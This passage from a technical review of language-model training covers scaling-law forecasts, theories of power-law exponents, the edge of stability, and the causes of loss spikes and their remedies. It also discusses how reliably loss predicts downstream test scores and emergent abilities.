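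Repeated text causes a different problem, because D in the formula stands for fresh tokens, and a model that reads 100 billion tokens four times learns less than it would from 400 billion different ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to cover repetition. The paper fits the extended formula to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters, then uses it to predict the loss of models of up to 600 million parameters that had read their text up to 64 times. It reports that the law "transfers cleanly", but the typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for the fit. An 8% error is too large for most decisions about a training run, since doubling a model's size reduces its loss by about 5% according to Kaplan and colleagues' rule.

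The learning-rate schedule can bias the loss measurements used for forecasting. The learning rate usually falls over the course of a run, and much of the improvement comes near the end. To save money, a team might train one model on 130 billion tokens and use its loss at 20 billion as the result for a shorter run. But the learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for 20 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore matched each schedule to the length of its run, and found that setting the schedule for over 25% more steps than the run would take clearly raised the loss.

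The formula may also have the wrong shape. Size and data contribute separately in it, so more text lowers a small model's loss by exactly as much as a large one's. Barkeshli and colleagues found that it often fitted their measurements much worse than other methods did. They prefer to fit one curve for each model size and another for each amount of data, and to fill in the gaps with a small neural network. This is sensible between measured runs, but a less obvious choice far beyond them, where there are no data to constrain a flexible model. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a related problem in their results. The best loss for each compute budget did not quite follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, so projections from their smallest models differed from those based on larger ones.

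A theory that let us calculate a and b would help with some of this, because the small runs would only have to determine the other three constants, and a high floor would be harder to confuse with a low one. If the theory required only the text, a team could also predict how a new mix would change the forecast.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

Theorists have proposed several mechanisms that would produce a power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them.

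One explanation starts from the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Suppose a network divides the space of inputs into small regions and gives a simple answer in each, and that the number of regions is proportional to the number of parameters. Halving the width of every region takes 4 times as many regions in two dimensions, but 1,024 times as many in ten. If the error is proportional to the width raised to some power k, then the exponent relating error to the number of parameters is k divided by the dimension. This explains why exponents are small for complicated data. But the dimension of written English is hard to determine, and k depends on how smooth the correct answers are.

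Another explanation treats language as a long list of separate skills, some much more common than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill matters in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(1+s), and models learn the common skills first. The skills after the first n then account for a share of cases proportional to 1/n^s. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameters, a equals s. A model also needs a minimum number of examples to learn a rare skill, and the same arithmetic gives b = s/(1+s).

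The fitted constants provide a check on this. If a is 0.34, b should be about 0.25. The printed value of 0.28 is fairly close, but Besiroglu and colleagues' value of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, is much too high. They point out that theorists have used the original constants in their explanations, so the software fault may have affected theory as well as practice. The mismatch counts only against this simple version of the account, since a model might not hold skills in proportion to its size.

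The third mechanism depends on the network more than on the data. A model that represents each word or idea as a direction in a space of limited width has more ideas than dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere. Two random directions in a space of width m have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If this interference is what limits the model, doubling the width halves the extra loss, whether or not some ideas are much more common than others. When a model grows in depth as well as width, its parameter count is roughly proportional to the width cubed, which would make the exponent a about 1/3. That is close to the measured value, but it depends on growing the model in this way.

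All three mechanisms can produce realistic exponents if theorists can choose the value of a quantity that nobody has measured, such as the dimension of text or the frequency of skills. A better test would be to measure each theory's inputs separately and then calculate the exponent from them.

### An exponent calculated from the text

Cagnetta and colleagues attempt this for the data exponent, b. They use two properties of the training text.

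The first is how much a longer context helps. With no context, the next token is very hard to guess. It is easier with 5 previous tokens and easier still with 50, but each extra token helps less than the one before. They find that the remaining uncertainty falls roughly as n^(−γ), where n is the number of previous tokens.

The other property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The word "dog" makes "barked" much more likely a few tokens later, but only slightly more likely 100 tokens later. The strongest such correlation measured at each distance n falls roughly as n^(−β).

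The argument connecting these numbers to the loss has three steps. A sample of D tokens contains random coincidences, whose typical size is proportional to 1/√D. A model can learn a correlation only if it is stronger than this noise, so with D tokens it can use context only up to a distance n* at which the correlation sinks into the noise:

n*^(−β) ∝ 1/√D, which gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The remaining uncertainty at that distance is proportional to n*^(−γ), so the loss that more data can remove is proportional to

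D^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). More text helps because it lets the model look further back.

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of any context within reach. If it learned this slowly, its mistakes at short distances would determine the loss instead. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that those mistakes shrank faster than the formula requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

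They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the value of longer context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, from the fading of correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Calculated exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, 95% interval from the eight smallest datasets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

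On TinyStories, the formula implies that 100 times as much text lets the model use about 14 times as much context and removes 57% of the loss that more data can remove.

The theory also makes a stricter prediction about how the loss falls with more data at each context length n. The curves for different context lengths should coincide when the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. When Cagnetta and colleagues tested this, the curves mostly did coincide. The exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β near 0.65 instead of 0.88. That value would make the exponent 0.25, but the model's overall loss still followed the calculated 0.185, a discrepancy that Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain.

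The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable constants, and it is progress on predicting scaling laws, which Simon and colleagues list among ten important open directions for theory. But the calculation requires trained language models as well as the text. The researchers had to estimate γ from the models' losses, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 67 million different contexts of just two tokens, too many to measure γ by counting. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, though, the central estimate of γ is based on only three points.

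They also fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the loss without first subtracting a floor, which Barkeshli and colleagues warn against. This may partly explain why their exponents are lower than the 0.28 and 0.37 from the two Chinchilla fits, although the text is also different. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifted down as they included larger datasets, and with 12 points its interval was 0.149 to 0.175. They expect the formula to break down once the usable context approaches the longest context the model can read, so this drift may not be evidence against the formula.

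The theory covers only runs in which a shortage of training text limits the model. Cagnetta and colleagues made their models large enough that extra parameters would not help, which took only 98 million parameters for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText. Their models could use a few tens of tokens of context, while current models can read over 100,000 at a time and train on trillions. The formula gives the scaling law's exponent for data but not its other four constants, which are the exponent for model size, the floor and the two multipliers. Nobody can yet use it to forecast the loss of a planned run without also training small models.

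### Power laws without language

Barkeshli and colleagues instead trained a small transformer on data without the structure of language. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. A walker followed a randomly chosen link at each step, and the transformer learned to predict where it would go next. Nothing in these data follows a power law. The points have similar numbers of links, about 13 on average, and the walker's position soon becomes unrelated to where it started.

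The transformer's loss followed a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted as a check had squared errors about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

The power law in dataset size, at least, is not very surprising, because even a program that only counted how often the walker took each link would have an extra loss proportional to 1/D. Estimates from random samples improve at roughly that rate whatever they are estimates of. A power law in a model's loss is therefore only weak evidence that language itself contains power laws. The size of the exponent is more informative, and Cagnetta and colleagues try to explain it.

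Barkeshli and colleagues also studied cases between the random walks and real language. They trained transformers on text generated by language models with four, two and one layers, and then on text in which each token depends only on the one before. As the text became simpler, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

That stability is some evidence against Cagnetta and colleagues' theory. Text from a one-layer model should have weaker long-range connections than real English, so γ and β should change, and the data exponent should change with them unless their changes offset each other. The stability does not refute the theory, because Barkeshli and colleagues subtracted a floor and measured the exponent at fixed model sizes, some of which were too small for a shortage of text to be the main limit. The theory also cannot apply to the simplest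 text, where looking back more than one token gives no benefit. Measuring γ and β on the intermediate texts, and comparing γ/(2β) with the exponents of models large enough for each text, would directly test whether the formula describes language models in general or only the two collections on which it has worked so far.

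## Keeping a training run stable

Forecasts of the final loss apply only to runs that finish. In some runs, the loss jumps partway through and stays high, and engineers have to return to a saved copy of the model or change the settings. Theory explains much of what keeps plain gradient descent stable. Engineers have remedies for several kinds of instability in large language models, but they cannot always say why these work.

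### The limit on a simple valley

Close to its lowest point, the loss is roughly a parabola, ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so each step multiplies the distance by a constant factor, as in the one-parameter model:

x(new) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1 and the swings across the valley grow. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190 the factor is −0.9, and ten steps shrink the distance to 35% of what it was. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and ten steps multiply the distance by 2.6.

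With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction, and the largest curvature (the sharpness) limits the learning rate. Suppose the curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another. At a learning rate of 0.09, the error shrinks in both directions. At 0.11, it still shrinks by 11% per step in the flatter direction but grows by 20% per step in the steeper one.

### Real networks at the limit

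*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that training can work even when the sharpness does not stay below the limit throughout, contrary to older theory. The researchers trained small networks on photographs from CIFAR-10, using all the training examples at every step, and measured the sharpness during training.

The sharpness rose almost continuously. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, it reached 200, and the parameters began to swing along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as expected from the parabola. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but the run did not diverge. The loss kept falling, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. They found it across several architectures and learning rates, with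 the sharpness settling near 2/η each time. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new limit of 300.

Momentum, which makes each step depend partly on earlier gradients, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share of the previous step that carries over. With β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 380. The sharpness again rose to the limit and levelled off.

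Engineers could avoid the edge by using a very low learning rate, but training would be too slow. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so avoiding the edge would have required a learning rate below 0.0009. In a smaller experiment, training took 3,700 steps at a rate low enough to avoid the edge and 1,000 steps at a higher rate.

### How the swings reduce the sharpness

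A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, but a network's curvature changes as its parameters move. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this is what prevents divergence. They added one more term to the usual approximation of the gradient. If the parameters are a distance x from the middle of the valley, along the sharpest direction u, then

gradient ≈ ∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

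The vector ∇S lists how fast the sharpness rises as each parameter increases. The middle term changes sign with every swing and makes the parameters jump back and forth. The last term keeps its sign because x² is never negative. Training moves against the gradient, so this term always pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the swing's size.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two equations then describe the process:

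x(new) = −(1 + ηy)x

y(new) = y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, ordinary training raises the sharpness by 0.1 per step, and a swing of size x lowers it by 100x². The sharpness has just reached its limit of 200, and x is 0.001. At first the swings have almost no effect on the sharpness, so it keeps climbing and the swings grow. After about 85 steps x passes 0.03, the two effects balance, and the sharpness peaks near 208. Because the sharpness is still above 200, the swings keep growing, to almost 0.1, and the sharpness falls by up to 0.8 per step. Once it drops below 200, the swings shrink. The sharpness bottoms out at about 192, and the cycle begins again. The equations have the same form as a standard model of predators and prey, whose populations also rise and fall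 in cycles.

Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation. Their analysis assumes that only one direction is at the limit, but real networks often have several. The swings then affect each other, and the detailed motion can be chaotic.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by following only the average path. Over many swings x averages to zero, so the middle term in the gradient disappears. The average of x² is not zero, so the last term remains. With one direction at the limit, the average parameters w change at the rate

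dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

In words, the average path follows ordinary gradient descent plus a penalty on sharpness, and σ², the average of x², sets the strength of the penalty. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η:

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

This equals 2α/β in the earlier notation. In the numerical example it is 0.001, because swings of that average size lower the sharpness by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 per step, which cancels the rise. The general version covers any number of directions, including none, in which case the penalty is zero.

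A central flow can be checked against a real run, parameter by parameter. Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10. After the sharpness reached the limit, around step 2,900, the real parameters stayed close to the central flow and moved steadily away from the path that ordinary theory predicts. The flow also correctly predicted the size of the swings, even when three directions were at the limit at once. It did similarly well in tests on other architectures.

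According to the theory, swinging across the valley also raises the loss above its level on the valley floor, by an average of σ²/η, which is 0.1 in the example. This may help explain why the loss drops when engineers lower the learning rate near the end of a run.

These results cover plain gradient descent and RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, when every step uses all the training data. Language models train on small random batches, where the sharpness depends on the learning rate and batch size but does not settle at a fixed value. Nobody has yet derived a central flow for this case. Central flows also become less accurate at high learning rates and after large jumps in the loss, and they tend to be less accurate with the loss function used for language models than with squared error.

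No one can calculate how fast the sharpness will rise in a realistic network either, so α has to be measured during training. Theorists have proved that the sharpness rises in a two-layer network, and the 2021 experiments found that it rises less when the network is wider or shallower, or the task is easier. Simon and colleagues class both the edge of stability and scaling laws as simple empirical laws. The edge of stability is closer to being explained, because self-stabilisation shows why the sharpness stops where it does.

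### What counts as a loss spike

In large runs, engineers mostly watch for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in an otherwise smoothly falling training loss. Some last a few steps and do no harm, but others ruin the model unless somebody intervenes.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, defines a loss spike by comparing each step's loss with the median over a recent window. A spike begins when the loss exceeds the median by more than five times the typical fluctuation, and ends when the gap has stayed below two typical fluctuations for three steps. For example, if the median is 0.90 and the typical fluctuation is 0.015, a spike begins when the loss rises above 0.975. In the first phase of training the largest model, half of the spikes in its final history lasted four steps or fewer. But in one attempt that the developers later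 discarded, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

Crossing the stability limit can make the loss spike in a model with only two parameters. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes training w₁ and w₂ so that their product is 1. At the solutions, the curvature is w₁² + w₂², so it is large when one parameter is much bigger than the other. When training starts where the curvature is high, with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2.11. Nobody has established whether spikes in large runs happen this way, and several have more specific causes.

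### Attention scores that keep growing

Attention gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 3 and 2 give shares of 73% and 27%. If training makes both scores ten times as large, the first position gets 99.995%, and the gradient that could correct this almost vanishes. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that the largest score climbs steadily during training, often almost linearly.

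Moonshot AI ran into this problem with Muon and added a correction called QK-Clip for Kimi K2. After each update, QK-Clip finds the attention heads whose largest score exceeds a threshold (100 for Kimi K2) and shrinks the weights that produce the query and the key, the two vectors being compared. If the largest score is 400, halving both sets of weights brings it down to 100.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model, in which several heads shared one set of key weights. In early experiments, repeated clipping shrank the shared weights faster than training could restore them, until they were nearly zero. The developers solved this by splitting the reduction unevenly between queries and keys. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training a vision model for driving with and without QK-Clip. The clipped run avoided the spikes and had a lower loss later in training.

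Capping attention scores does not remove every instability. In *Musec* (2026), small language models trained at high learning rates did better with Kimi's method than with ordinary Muon, but their loss still oscillated, and some runs failed to converge. High scores are also not always dangerous, so a rising score is a better warning sign than a high one. In *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), the largest score in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was about 4,800, 48 times Kimi's threshold, but it changed by no more than 1% during fine-tuning with either AdamW or Muon.

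### Adam's outdated averages

Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its recent squares. The setting β₂ is the fraction of the old average kept at each step. If the gradients become very small and β₂ is 0.999, the average falls to a quarter after about 1,400 steps, and the same gradient then produces a step twice as large. Doubling the step size in this way has the same effect on stability as doubling the curvature.

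*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces this process through seven loss spikes in a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each spike, the averages for some weights decayed at almost exactly the rate set by β₂, so new gradients were contributing almost nothing. The curvature along the gradient, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, then stayed above the stability limit of 2/η for a while, and the loss jumped. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes, because the average then adapts faster when the gradients change.

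This cannot be the only cause of spikes in large runs. The K2-Horizon developers set β₂ to 0.95, so their averages adapted within a few dozen steps, but they still recorded hundreds of spikes.

Scheduled changes can also destabilise training with Adam. *COPUS* (2026) attributes spikes at batch size increases to the learning rate rising immediately while Adam's average still reflects the old gradients. Such spikes are the easiest to diagnose because they coincide with a planned change. Those in *COPUS* disappeared within a few steps without intervention.

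### Rounding errors that build up

Most large runs do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that saves time and memory but stores only two or three significant decimal digits. The numbers it can represent are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 0.5 apart between 64 and 128.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can ruin a run that has looked stable for a long time. A language model's final layer gives every possible next token a score, called an output logit. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. With AdamW, the logits tend to drift together in this way because it rescales the updates for common and rare tokens differently.

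Suppose two tokens have logits of 1 and 1.2. Their probabilities are 45% and 55% if we ignore all other tokens. If both logits drift up by 100, BF16 rounds them to the same number and the probabilities become equal.

Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models for about 28 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The run whose final layer used only BF16 failed first, one that mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic failed later, and one with a 32-bit final layer stayed stable. The logits grew in all three runs, so growth alone did not cause the failures. The rounding error rose by orders of magnitude before each failure, so engineers can monitor it for warning signs while the loss still looks normal.

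Several remedies work besides 32-bit arithmetic. Z-loss penalizes logits that drift far from zero, and another method subtracts the average drift after every step. Chen and colleagues propose training the final layer with plain gradient descent plus momentum, which does not cause the drift. All of these remedies keep the rounding error small. This is one of the best-explained instabilities in language models, although weight decay delays the problem, and the experiments used none and set very high learning rates.

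Rounding can also cause problems in FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a failure in which the rounding errors were biased in one direction instead of cancelling out, which corrupted the weight updates.

### Bad batches and going back

Engineers often suspect the data, because a loss spike starts at a particular batch. Google's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022. Each time, they went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that seemed to have triggered it.

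Skipping the batches that trigger a loss spike lets a run continue, but it may leave the model just as unstable. In Chen and colleagues' small models, it only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well.

Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from 0.9 to about 18, and the run restarted from step 199,500. Of the six restarted attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. When the engineers went back to step 196,000 instead, the run passed the same point without trouble. If the batches came in the same order, as they normally do after a restart, the state of the model and optimizer must have contributed to the spike, because the data alone would have caused it again. More spikes followed, and near step 200,520 the run restarted from the same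 saved copy over forty times before restarting from an earlier one got it past that point.

The K2-Horizon developers found that the size of the gradient predicted spikes only in the last ten steps before them, when the spike may already have begun, so monitoring it would have given the engineers little warning.

### A remedy without an explanation

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also found rollbacks inadequate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. The developers traced their spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, and noticed that the router, which chooses experts for each token, seemed to make these values worse.

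They introduced two remedies. The simpler one limits some of the numbers inside each expert to between −10 and 10, and caps others at 10. The other, anticipatory routing, chooses experts using the model's parameters from some steps earlier, while the rest of the calculation uses the current ones, so an update no longer changes an expert's output and the choice of expert at the same time. Anticipatory routing makes training about 20% slower, so the system switches it on only after a spike and later switches it off.

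DeepSeek reports that both remedies worked without harming the model's performance, but says the theoretical reason they work is an open question. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict whether they would help a model with a different kind of router.

### Whether small models give warning

Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate in models of 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters and reproduced spikes like those of much larger models. Engineers can use such small runs to see what might go wrong in a larger one and to test remedies with little compute.

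Predicting whether a particular large run will be stable is much harder. The K2-Horizon developers used the same definition of a spike for every model size. These are the rates per 100,000 steps, including spikes in attempts that they later discarded:

| Parameters | Spikes | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 21 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 46 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 10 | 1.2 |
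| 36 billion, 4.6 billion active | 3 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, 23 billion active, first phase | 127 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, 23 billion active, second phase | 45 | 4.6 |

The largest model was the least stable, but instability did not rise steadily with size among the smaller ones. The 7-billion-parameter model spiked nearly five times as often as the 32-billion-parameter one, although both were trained on the same batches in the same order. Besides being bigger, the largest model was trained on different data with larger batches, and it lacked a change to the normalisation layers that the developers credit with making four of the smaller models more stable.

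Some instabilities do not appear in small models. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that chemistry models with fewer than 10 layers had no spikes, and that spikes became more frequent as depth increased. Much lower learning rates prevented the spikes but left a higher final loss. Instability can also appear only late in a long run. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models on 240 tokens per parameter, at different learning rates. Their losses were almost identical for most of training, but then the loss of the model with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered. A trial at the usual 20 tokens per parameter would have ended long before the rise began.

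## Forecasting which tasks the model will master

To predict whether a model will be able to solve equations or write working programs, engineers need two formulas. The first forecasts the model's loss, and the second converts that loss into a score on a particular test. The second formula fails much more often than the first.

### From compute to loss to score

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes the usual two-step procedure. Engineers train small models, for example of up to a billion parameters, and record each one's loss and test score. They fit a power law to get from compute to loss. Then they fit an S-shaped logistic curve to get from loss to score. In a typical form, it reads:

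score = floor + (100% − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

The floor is the score expected from guessing, such as 25% on four-option questions. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the floor and 100%, and k sets how steeply the score climbs. To forecast a large model's score, the engineers calculate its loss from its compute and read the score off the curve at that loss.

Some teams use a loss closer to the test itself. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), the developers of Llama 3 predicted the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, then converted that into a score. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a separate curve for each of 17 tasks and uses their average to predict a combined score on 22 tasks. At about 1.2 × 10²¹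 FLOP, the predicted score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. These are very close, but errors on individual tasks can cancel in an average. The researchers also fitted the curves to measurements from the same comparison, which made this an easier test than a forecast published in advance.

### Where the errors come from

The second step can magnify an error from the first. The two Chinchilla fits differed by 0.037 in the loss they forecast for a model of Chinchilla's size. On a test with four options per question, k = 10 and L₀ = 2, a difference of that size can change the score by almost 7 percentage points, since a model with a loss of 2.000 would score 62.5% and one with a loss of 1.963 would score 69.4%.

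Small models' scores also give little indication of where the curve starts to climb or how steeply. On the same test, models with losses of 2.7, 2.6 and 2.5 would score 25.1%, 25.2% and 25.5%. With 1,000 questions, a score typically varies by about 1.4 points through chance, so all three models would appear to be guessing.

One remedy is to measure how much probability a model gives the correct answer, even when it never produces that answer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* does this for mathematics, trivia and programming tests on which small models do little better than guessing. The measure improved steadily as the general loss fell.

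A lower loss does not always mean a better score. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose scores rose as its loss fell during the first stage of training. In the second stage, which used a different mix of text, runs with lower final losses had worse scores. The developers suspect that the new mix did not match the tests.

Measures tailored to each task can reduce this problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict scores at 1.4 million steps. Forecasts based on the loss on web text were typically off by 5.9 points and those based on compute by 5.5, while those based on task-specific measures were off by only 2.4.

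### Smooth progress that looks sudden

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if every token in it is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰ and a 100-token answer right with probability p¹⁰⁰:

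| Accuracy per token | Exact answers, 10 tokens | Exact answers, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

If accuracy per token rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of ten-token answers that are entirely correct rises from about 11% to 60%. For much longer answers, that share stays below 1% over the same range and rises steeply only as accuracy per token gets closer to 1.

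Real mistakes are not independent, because an early wrong token often makes the rest of the answer wrong. But the calculation shows that the score can jump without a jump in learning. A forecaster who tracks accuracy per token could predict this kind of jump.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Scoring does not explain every case. Zhao, Qin and colleagues point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that even in Schaeffer's analysis, about 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained abrupt. They suspected that training only one model of each size was misleading researchers.

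To check, they trained 200 small transformers at each size, varying only the random seed. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might have seen several failures followed by a success and concluded that the ability appeared at a threshold.

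Models with a single layer never succeeded, so there was also a real threshold. But it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a smoother measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the strict scoring did not cause it.

They also tested the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to different random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Some copies never learned to give a valid answer and scored close to 0%, while the others scored 25% or more. A version three times as large reliably scored at about the level of guessing or better.

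The training losses of the 80 copies formed one smooth cluster, so even a perfect loss forecast would not have shown which copies would succeed. This experiment is mostly about learning an answer format, and resetting two layers is a poor substitute for pretraining a model from scratch 80 times. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that loss determines ability.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) later looked inside the models for the cause. They used five of the smaller sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they measured when ten models trained from different seeds learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different times. Some smaller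 models never did.

In the run the researchers examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model. At the same time, several attention heads switched from attending almost evenly to all earlier tokens to picking out the relevant ones, much as induction heads do. The researchers then inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the copy from just before it, which was enough to produce most of the improvement.

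So a learned mechanism is behind this jump, and further experiments give some idea of why such mechanisms are hard to learn. In artificial tasks, learning became more abrupt as the context grew longer. When the researchers pushed the attention scores towards the correct pattern, the models learned almost at once.

For a real task, nobody can work out from the dataset and seed when the necessary attention patterns will form, and a laboratory that trains one large model sees only one outcome. For a task at the edge of a model's abilities, the chance of success may therefore be a more useful forecast than the average score. If three runs in ten would score 90% and the rest 0%, the average is 27%, even though no run would get that score.

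### How often a simple law fits

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the step from loss to score works. They went back to results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks, and compared each task's scores with the models' losses. In the best case, the relationship is

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

which becomes a straight line if we plot the score against e^(c × loss). A straight line is easy to extend to larger models.

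Scores on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close to following a predictable trend as the loss improved. On the other 28, the scores were too noisy, showed no trend, jumped, changed direction, or got worse as the loss improved.

Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse the experiment's conclusion. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, another large text collection. To compare them fairly, researchers have to measure the loss of both groups on the same text. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models scored higher at the same loss. The models and their CoQA scores were the same both times. RedPajama contains code, which probably lowered its models' loss on code without making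 them any better at conversation.

Other changes affected whether scores followed a regular trend. On the CommonsenseQA test, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in another group's. The other group used more answer choices per question, and other details differed too.

The 39% comes from one set of experiments, and better testing might raise it. For example, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the other group's results because the models' losses were too similar, but they did show one in Gadre's results, which covered a wider range. In the pre-norm study, which Lourie also led, he and his co-authors argue that score forecasts have all the tuning problems of loss forecasts and some of their own. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and think that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties.

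*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* appears to contradict them. In its experiments, models of all sizes fell on a single curve relating loss to score, whichever method the researchers had used to stretch a limited supply of text. But the curve shows the average score on five tests, which hides irregularities in each. That average may be enough for a developer who wants a generally better model, but it is less helpful for predicting whether the model will be able to do a particular task.

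### A predictor with no assumed formula

If no single formula fits most tasks, a program might instead learn the typical shapes from past runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer called NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, each with scores for 66 tasks. NeuNeu bases its forecast on a run's scores so far, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

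The researchers gave NeuNeu the first 20% of each unseen training run and compared its predictions with the scores in the remaining 80%. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, versus 3.56 for logistic curves, which had the unfair advantage of using the true future losses.

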